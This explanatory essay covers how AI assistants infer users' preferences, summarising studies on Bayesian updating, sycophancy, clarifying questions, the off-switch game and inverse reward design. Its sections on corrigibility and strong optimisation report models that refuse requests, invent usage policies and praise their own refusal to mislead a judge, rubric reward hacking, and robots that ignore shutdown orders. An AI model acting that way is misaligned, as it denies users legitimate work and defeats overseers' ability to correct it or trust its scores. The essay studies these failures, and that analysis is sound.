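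The claim in the title rests on another test, in which the researchers put the beliefs they had extracted with probes into the Bayesian Assistant's formula for choosing a flight. Agreement with the assistant's recommendations rose only from 84 to 86 per cent for the model trained on that assistant, but from 69 to 78 per cent for the model trained on correct answers. The first model was already using its beliefs about as well as the formula could, so its remaining errors seem to come from the beliefs themselves.

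This conclusion fits some models better than others. The formula added 3 points for Llama but 7 for Qwen, and implanting a belief in Qwen changed its recommendations barely more often than chance. Linear probes may also miss part of what a model represents. If so, models have better beliefs than the probes detect, but use them less well than they appear to.

The study is partly encouraging about preferences that a model starts out doubting. If a trained model acts on its beliefs about as well as they allow, then evidence that changes the belief should also change the action. But the resident still has to wait for the belief to change, and a small change may not be enough. The model changed its recommendation in 88 per cent of the cases that called for the largest shifts in belief, but in only 66 per cent of those that called for the smallest. A faint habit might therefore shift the assistant's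 belief for some time before it affected what the assistant did with the door.

Tsvilodub and colleagues did not directly test whether a model can learn preferences it initially considers unlikely. They use "prior" to mean the model's belief after four rounds, rather than its expectation before any interaction with the user. Their fine-tuning also treated all 624 users as equally likely, so no user's preferences started with a probability below 1 in 624 (about nine bits), whereas a one-in-a-million goal would start at about twenty bits. It is still unknown whether a trained model could learn a goal that it initially considered that unlikely.

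They also examined how the model combines its evidence. When they blocked information so that each round could draw only on the previous round's feedback, agreement with the Bayesian Assistant fell from 84 to 56 per cent. When they let the last round draw on all the earlier feedback but blocked the steps in between, agreement fell only to 68 per cent. The model therefore seems to rely more on the whole history than on a running estimate carried from round to round. If so, an assistant that discards old conversations would lose much of what it had learned about the resident, unless it also kept a written summary.

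### Changing the guess too readily

An assistant can also revise its guess too much. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model defers to a user against the evidence. Users are usually the best authority on their own preferences, so deferring is often right, but it is a mistake when the system treats weak evidence as conclusive. If the resident has left the door open for two weeks and then shuts it one night on her way to bed, the assistant has about 17 bits of evidence that she prefers it open and two bits against, so it should barely change its guess. It should also barely change its guess if she says "no, it's fine" out of politeness.

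The Bayesian Assistant has this fault, despite its exact arithmetic, because its human model assumes that people never make mistakes. If a reward function conflicts with even one choice, its probability drops to zero and stays there. According to Tsvilodub and colleagues, the Bayesian Assistant matched the user's true preference in the fifth round 81 per cent of the time when all her choices were careful. The figure fell to 68 per cent when one choice was random and to 42 per cent when three were.

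A small allowance for error would make the damage reversible. Suppose the program assumed that users choose against their preferences 10 per cent of the time, split equally between the other two flights. A choice that contradicts the true reward but fits a rival would then have a probability of 0.05 under the true reward and 0.9 under the rival, which shifts the odds towards the rival by a factor of 18. One later choice that fits the true reward and contradicts the rival would shift them back.

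In the study by Qiu and colleagues, participants' choices matched their stated preferences only about 60 per cent of the time, either because people make many such slips or because their stated preferences were incomplete. The models trained on the Bayesian Assistant predicted these people better than the Bayesian Assistant did. Fine-tuned Gemma also outperformed it with simulated users who chose at random 10 to 60 per cent of the time. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to language models being more robust to noise. They may be right, but their Bayesian program had the wrong model of how real people choose, so a fairer comparison would use one that allows for slips.

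### Early commitment and finding out by asking

Ma and colleagues mention agents with the opposite problem, which commit early and don't recover. If an assistant commits to its first impression, its performance should depend on which evidence comes first. When Tsvilodub and colleagues shuffled the first four rounds, neither fine-tuned version of Gemma agreed with the Bayesian Assistant significantly more or less often. Language models can therefore avoid committing early, at least when the user supplies the right answer after every round.

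In open conversation, the model's own questions determine what evidence it gets. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) gave simulated users one to three preferences, which the users revealed only in answer to a question. An assistant could ask up to ten questions, one at a time, and after each reply had to give a complete answer to the user's request. A judge ended the conversation as soon as an answer satisfied every preference. GPT-4o played both the user and the judge.

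One user, who avoids spicy food, asked for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asked which cuisines she liked, whether she wanted fine dining or something casual, and whether she had any dietary restrictions. The third question revealed that she avoids spicy food. Qwen2.5-7B also began with cuisine, but then asked which Indian region interested her, which dishes she liked from that region, and whether she was visiting for a festival. It asked about dietary restrictions only in its fifth question. Each question made sense given her last answer, but together they kept the conversation on one subject. Until then, it had asked nothing that could contradict its guess that she was an adventurous eater.

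Success depended heavily on the topic. When users had three hidden preferences, the assistants satisfied about 90 per cent of those who asked about medical care but only 20 to 50 per cent of those who asked for help with shopping. A model trained on many medical consultations may have learned which questions to ask. If so, a good prior over questions could partly substitute for a good prior over goals.

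The assistant's two most common errors were neglecting or contradicting a preference after discovering it, and applying it only in part. The gap between the preferences untrained Gemma reported and the flights it recommended looks like a related failure.

Assistants did much better when users objected to their drafts. Tsaknakis and colleagues ran a version of their text-summary task in which the user could comment on a draft instead of answering the question. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 64 to 100 per cent on patents and from 71 to 98 per cent on Wikipedia articles. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate also rose, but only from 67 to 80 per cent on Wikipedia. This supports the view that stating a preference can overcome a poor prior. But the simulated users were given their preferences in writing, and Tsaknakis and colleagues think that real users rarely know their preferences so well or stay so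 engaged.

### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all the language models in these three studies with stronger ones. The reanalysis appeared in October 2026 but used the same small models as the original, because it required the fine-tuned versions and access to their internal activity. The flight results give some reason to expect progress. Over five rounds, Llama 3 70B improved by 13 points and the 8B version by only 2. The larger Qwen model improved by 7 points and the smaller one did not improve. But Gemma 2 27B gained only 3 points, so size alone does not reliably predict improvement.

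Models trained to reason before answering might also update better. Prompting Gemma to reason didn't help, but that is weak evidence about models trained to reason, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether their method would improve such models further. The personalisation tests of GPT-5-Chat and GPT-5.5 don't settle the question because they didn't track how a model's guess changes as evidence accumulates. Researchers could rerun the flight task on a current model fairly easily. It would be most useful to learn whether users whose preferences are far from the model's prior still get worse recommendations after five rounds, or after thirty.

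## What goes wrong when the true goal has little weight, and what helps

An assistant that guesses the wrong goal may still do little harm if it asks before acting, stops when told to, and doesn't pursue its guess too far. Each safeguard weakens as the assistant assigns less probability to the true goal.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a question costs the resident 1 unit of annoyance, and acting on the wrong goal would cost her 50 in total. If her true goal has probability $p$ and asking would reveal it, the question saves her $50p$ on average. With a cost of $c$ and an avoidable loss of $L$, asking pays only if

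$$p\,L > c$$

With these numbers, the assistant should ask about the cupboard door only if it gives her goal a probability above 0.02. If that probability is one in a million, the expected saving is 0.00005, so it shuts the door without asking.

If only one household in a million has this goal, not asking is the right policy on average, since asking everyone would cause a million units of annoyance to save 50. That policy suits nearly every other household but fails this resident. But if one household in thirty has the goal and the assistant still assigns it a probability of one in a million, not asking is a mistake even on average, because asking would cause only 30 units of annoyance for every 50 saved.

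Watching her can raise the probability of her goal to the 2 per cent threshold. A goal that starts at one in a million needs about 14 bits of evidence to get there, which takes 12 nights of the clear habit. The assistant would ask at that point, four or five nights before her goal became as likely as the usual one. A goal that starts at 1 in 100 passes the threshold after the assistant sees one open door.

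The threshold also depends on the stakes. If the assistant is about to throw away a chipped mug that may be a keepsake, the loss might be 5,000, and a one-in-5,000 chance that it is a keepsake would justify a question. But the assistant can throw the mug away only once, so it has no earlier occasions to learn from. The threshold also rises when people don't answer frankly. If the resident is sometimes too polite to say that she minds, so that a question reveals her goal in only 40 per cent of cases, the threshold for asking about the door rises from 0.02 to 0.05.

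### When the assistant stops deferring

A person can also correct an assistant by stopping it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a robot has reason to let her. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the person, who knows $U$ although the robot doesn't. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The benefit of waiting over the better of the other two options is

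$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she lets the robot proceed. If she always chooses correctly, $\Delta$ is never negative, because she stops the robot only when the action would harm her. It is above zero whenever the robot gives any probability to both a good and a bad result. With a perfect human, then, one chance in a million of harm is enough to keep the robot waiting for permission.

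A robot that is certain of $U$ will wait for a person's decision only if that person never makes mistakes, so it won't wait for real people. Overruling the person is a fault only when the robot's confidence is misplaced, and sometimes it is the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

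In less extreme cases, the outcome depends on the prior. Suppose an action is worth 1 to the resident if she has the usual goal and −50 if she has the rare one, which has probability $p$. She makes the wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$ in either case. Waiting is better than acting at once if

$$50\,p\,(1-\varepsilon) > \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

If she errs one time in twenty, the assistant waits only if $p$ is above about 1 in 950. If $p$ is one in a million, it waits only for someone who errs less than once in 20,000 decisions, which probably excludes everyone. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also allows for human error, and finds that a system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility.

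Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when the system's beliefs are wrong. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games. In his main example, a robot chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. One time in ten, a programming error flips a sign and the robot calculates $2 + 52\theta$. The risky route then appears to be worth 2 or 54, so the robot takes it whatever the person orders. If $\theta$ is 1, she loses 50. This happens 5 per cent of the time, which gives an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, while the most she can win is 2.

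An off switch on the risky route doesn't help if the robot is free to ignore it. The faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from stopping, whatever it concludes about $\theta$ from her order to stop.

Carey adds that, with a trivial change to the example, a wrong prior causes the same problem. Suppose the formula is correct, but the robot gives $\theta = 1$ a probability of one in a million and assumes that the person gives the wrong order one time in 200. Her order to stop multiplies the odds of $\theta = 1$ by 199, which brings them to about one in 5,000. Stopping is the better choice only if the probability is above 1 in 26, so the robot carries on. A second order raises the probability to just below that threshold and a third raises it above, whereas with the sign error no number of orders would make the robot stop. This calculation assumes that the robot treats each order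 as fresh evidence, but a person who is mistaken will often repeat the mistake, so the robot may give the later orders much less weight.

The direct remedy is to build the robot so that it must stop when ordered, whatever it believes. In Carey's example, the person can then order the safe route and stop the robot if it disobeys, which earns her 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot avoids the place where the switch works if it can. Designers could also reward the robot for being switched off, but a large reward makes even a correct robot shut itself down, and a reward that exactly compensates it works only if avoiding the switch reduces the robot's reward. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify separately, in a system that has no incentive to avoid it. This would address the failure to defer, but it wouldn't make the assistant ask questions or give it information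 about what the resident wants.

### What strong optimisation finds

A small weight on the true goal also affects how the assistant plans. Suppose it picks the plan with the highest expected reward across the goals it considers. A plan that gains 1 under the usual goal and loses 50 under the resident's goal is worth carrying out whenever her goal has a probability below about 2 per cent.

An assistant that only decides whether to shut a door will rarely find a plan much worse than shutting it. One that searches thousands of plans might find that child locks keep the doors shut all day, which scores slightly higher under the usual goal but also keeps the resident's cat from reaching its bed. The longer the assistant searches, the more likely the winning plan is to score well by sacrificing something that the favoured reward leaves out.

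*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a language model trained on medical questions with rewards for satisfying a written rubric. When three leading language models judged answers by the rubric, they preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8 per cent of prompts. When the same kind of judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. The paper attributes the reversal to omissions in the rubric, since even judges that applied it well preferred the trained model. The judges without a rubric were also language models, so their preference doesn't prove that the answers got worse for patients, but such a large reversal is still evidence that they did.

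A better judge may only change what the trained model exploits. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on the scores of small judges and checked the results with a stronger judge, whose ratings the small judges had learned to predict. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, their scores kept rising during training while the stronger judge's scores began to fall. When the small judges reasoned first, the stronger judge's scores also rose, but because the trained models had learned to mislead it. The models refused the request, invented a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and added an assessment that the refusal was appropriate.

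These findings support Soares's side of the argument with Barnett about whether a language model could serve as a value function. A judge that is reliable on ordinary answers can be unreliable on answers that training has selected for their high scores. Both experiments measured general quality, though, not whether people with unusual goals suffer more. They probably do, because a judge that gives their goals almost no weight leaves out something that matters to them.

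### Mixing in a flat prior

The simplest remedy for a small prior is to raise it. A designer can keep 95 per cent of the language model's prior and spread the other 5 per cent evenly over a list of 10,000 goals:

$$P'(\theta) = 0.95\,P(\theta) + \frac{0.05}{10{,}000}$$

Every goal on the list then has a probability of at least five in a million, so it needs at most about 17.6 bits of evidence to reach even odds with a near-certain rival. The log probability of common goals falls by at most 0.07 bits. The table converts bits into nights at 1.2 bits a night.

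| Goal and the model's probability for it | Bits needed before mixing | Bits needed after | Nights before | Nights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the list, 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| On the list, 1 in a million | 19.9 | 17.4 | 16.6 | 14.5 |
| On the list, 1 in a billion | 29.9 | 17.6 | 24.9 | 14.7 |
| Not on the list, 1 in a billion | 29.9 | 30.0 | 24.9 | 25.0 |

Mixing saves the one-in-a-billion goal ten nights, but only if that goal is on the list. The designer can't solve this by listing every possible goal, because giving infinitely many goals the same positive probability would make the total exceed one. A longer list also lowers the minimum probability for each goal, which falls to five in a hundred million, or 24.3 bits, with a million goals. If a language model writes the list, it is least likely to include the goals that most need protection.

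A probability of five in a million is still far too low to justify asking about any one goal, but an open question covers all the goals on the list, which together have a probability of 5 per cent. If the resident would lose 50 when any goal on the list is missed, and would mention hers when asked, the open question prevents an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the loss of 1 from asking it.

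The combined probability also matters for deference, because the robot in the off-switch game needs only the probability that its action is harmful, regardless of which goal makes it harmful. Suppose that one in a hundred of the listed goals would make shutting the door harmful, and that these goals have a combined probability of 0.0005. The assistant will then wait for a person who errs up to about one time in 40, instead of one time in 20,000. Mixing therefore helps with both asking and deferring, but it does little to restrain strong optimisation. If a plan gains 1 under the usual goal and loses 50 under all of those goals, the risk reduces its expected value by only 0.025, so the assistant still carries it out.

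Even if the designer spread half the prior evenly over the list, common goals would lose only one bit. But the assistant would then act as if half of all households wanted something drawn at random from the list, and it would hesitate over almost everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a similar choice, in which a designer builds a robot for unknown customers and can make it less certain than the evidence warrants. The extra doubt gave the robot more reason to wait for the customer's decision but lowered the robot's average value to them, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

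A designer with data from earlier users can learn a better prior instead of flattening the old one. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) tested this with simulated students who each asked a tutor 24 questions. For each question, the system showed answers in two of six teaching styles, and the student chose one. The system used completed sessions to learn what mixture of preferences students tend to have, and started each new student from that mixture. It was tested on three groups of new students, including one where every student had two personal quirks, such as disliking numbered lists. On a scale where showing random pairs scores 0 and always showing the student's two best answers scores 100, it scored between 44 and 48 with the three groups.

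That was more than half the score of a reference method that knew each student's best settings in advance. A prior learned this way should give about the right weight to ordinary goals and to rare goals that recur across users. It can't give much weight to a goal that no earlier user had. Puech and colleagues fixed the six styles in advance, so the right answer was always among them.

### Treating the instruction as evidence

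Another remedy changes how the assistant plans. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the observation that a designer who writes down a reward has particular situations in mind. The robot should therefore treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, and trust it only for situations like those. They assume that a designer tends to write a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

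$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\!\left(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \,\middle|\, \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}\right]\right)$$

Here $\tilde{w}$ is the set of weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ is the set she intended, and $\tilde{M}$ is the training environment. When the robot follows $\tilde{w}$ in $\tilde{M}$, it takes the path $\xi$, which has features $\phi(\xi)$. The parameter $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. If two intended rewards would lead to the same behaviour in training, we can't tell from the written reward which one she intended.

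In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She has never thought about lava, so the training environment contains none, and her written reward would have worked equally well there whether she hated lava or loved it. After inference, the robot is therefore still very uncertain about the weight on lava.

The robot then samples a set of possible rewards $w_i$ from its posterior and chooses the path that does best under the least favourable of them:

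$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{i}\; w_i^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

Some of the sampled rewards penalise lava heavily, so the robot goes around it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small grid maps by counting how often the robot entered lava. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. In one version, the designer had left lava out of the reward. In another, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. In the hardest versions, nothing identified lava, and the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each square. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. Both did worse when software first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the software sometimes labelled lava as the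 target.

In the kitchen example, suppose the resident got a cat after telling the assistant to keep every door shut. An assistant reasoning this way would recognise that her instruction didn't account for a door with a cat behind it. It would give serious weight to rewards under which shutting that door is terrible, and so would leave the door alone.

Planning for the worst case addresses strong optimisation most directly, because the worst case counts fully even if its probability is small, but the assistant considers only the rewards it samples. Lava was easy to guard against because the posterior on its weight was so wide that any reasonable sample included bad values. A goal with a posterior probability of one in a million has only a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing among a thousand samples. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the method needs a prior that gives weight to something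 close to the true reward.

The caution also makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, even a pot of gold. If the assistant could sample every conceivable goal, every plan would look terrible under at least one of them, and the method would need a standard for comparing bad options. For example, when the researchers set the robot's starting position as the zero point, a very uncertain robot tried to stay where it was. Doing nothing is often safe on a grid but dangerous in a kitchen where a toddler can reach bleach in an open cupboard. The researchers suggest using the uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer, which would help with the failure to ask.

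### Choosing what to ask

An assistant can try to find the goal by asking questions instead of waiting for evidence. In one design, a language model writes whatever question seems most useful. In another, the system keeps explicit probabilities, calculates which question would reduce its uncertainty most, and uses the language model to word it.

The second design makes better use of each answer but can neglect rare goals. A truthful answer to a yes-or-no question about a goal with probability $p$ provides on average

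$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. Asking whether the resident prefers tea or coffee, if the assistant has no idea, provides one bit. Asking about a one-in-a-million goal for her cupboard provides about 0.00002. An assistant that always asked the most informative question would settle the tea, the coffee and a great many other matters before it reached the door. Choosing questions by the loss they are likely to prevent would be better, because it moves high-stakes goals up the order, but it is the asking rule again and still depends on $p$.

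Questions that don't name a goal avoid this problem. The assistant could show the resident a picture of the kitchen as it plans to leave it and ask what she would change. She can then point to the shut door, even though the assistant never thought of it. In the experiment by Tsaknakis and colleagues, letting users comment on a draft raised success rates for much the same reason. Asking this way addresses the failure to ask and adds goals missing from the list of candidates. It misses whatever she doesn't notice in the picture or can't explain, and it doesn't help if the assistant would discount her answer as a mistake.

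### How much asking people want

An assistant that asked about everything would find more rare goals, but its users might soon stop answering. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured when people want an assistant to ask. Annotators read 500 conversations in five languages and chose the reply they liked best. In some conversations the user had clearly stated a preference, in some the preference had become uncertain, and in others it had changed. For example, a user might say she likes savoury food, later mention exploring bakeries, and later still say she has come to enjoy something sweet. The table gives the percentage of choices for each kind of reply.

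| What the reply does | Preference clear (%) | Preference uncertain (%) | Preference changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the stated preference | 90.4 | 8.5 | 6.2 |
| Asks for missing information | 2.4 | 27.0 | 20.0 |
| Checks whether the preference still holds | 2.0 | 28.4 | 24.6 |
| Offers several options | 4.0 | 26.6 | 23.0 |
| Acknowledges a change and adapts | 1.2 | 9.5 | 26.2 |

People rarely wanted a question when the preference was clear, but when it wasn't, they nearly always wanted something other than immediate action. Eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, still mainly acted on the old preference in 59 per cent of their replies when the preference was uncertain and 52 per cent when it had changed.

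The models sometimes asked needless questions and sometimes failed to ask when they should have. When the preference was clear, they failed on about 17 per cent of turns, and 21.4 per cent of those failures were needless questions, which is roughly 4 per cent of all replies on clear preferences. When the preference was uncertain, they failed on 63 per cent of turns, and around 40 per cent of those failures came from not asking, which is about a quarter of all replies on uncertain preferences. These models would fail users by not asking more often than they would annoy them with unnecessary questions.

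The models could usually identify a suitable reply. Given four replies, two of them acceptable, they chose correctly 82 per cent of the time when the preference was uncertain, but only 37 per cent of the replies they wrote themselves were suitable. When Dey and colleagues told them which kind of reply to give, they gave it on 95 per cent of turns. This resembles the gap between the preferences Gemma reported and the flights it recommended, since in both cases the model seemed to have the information it needed but failed to use it.

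Prompting didn't fix the problem. Worked examples raised the share of suitable replies by 3.5 points for uncertain preferences and 4.7 points for changed ones, but lowered it by 3.4 points for clear ones, so the models mainly became more cautious in all three cases. Even telling them which preferences were clear, uncertain or changed made almost no difference. Training worked better, with four smaller open models rising from 48 to 55.5 per cent with ordinary reinforcement learning. They reached 65.5 per cent when they were also rewarded for internally preparing the kind of reply people prefer in that situation.

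Such training addresses the failure to ask, but only for preferences that have already come up. The simulated users all stated or hinted at their preferences, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would ask about a wish nobody had mentioned. It also doesn't measure how bothersome questions are to the person answering them. The annotators read other people's conversations and never had to answer questions. The resident would have to answer the assistant every evening, and the asking rule has to account for how much that bothers her.
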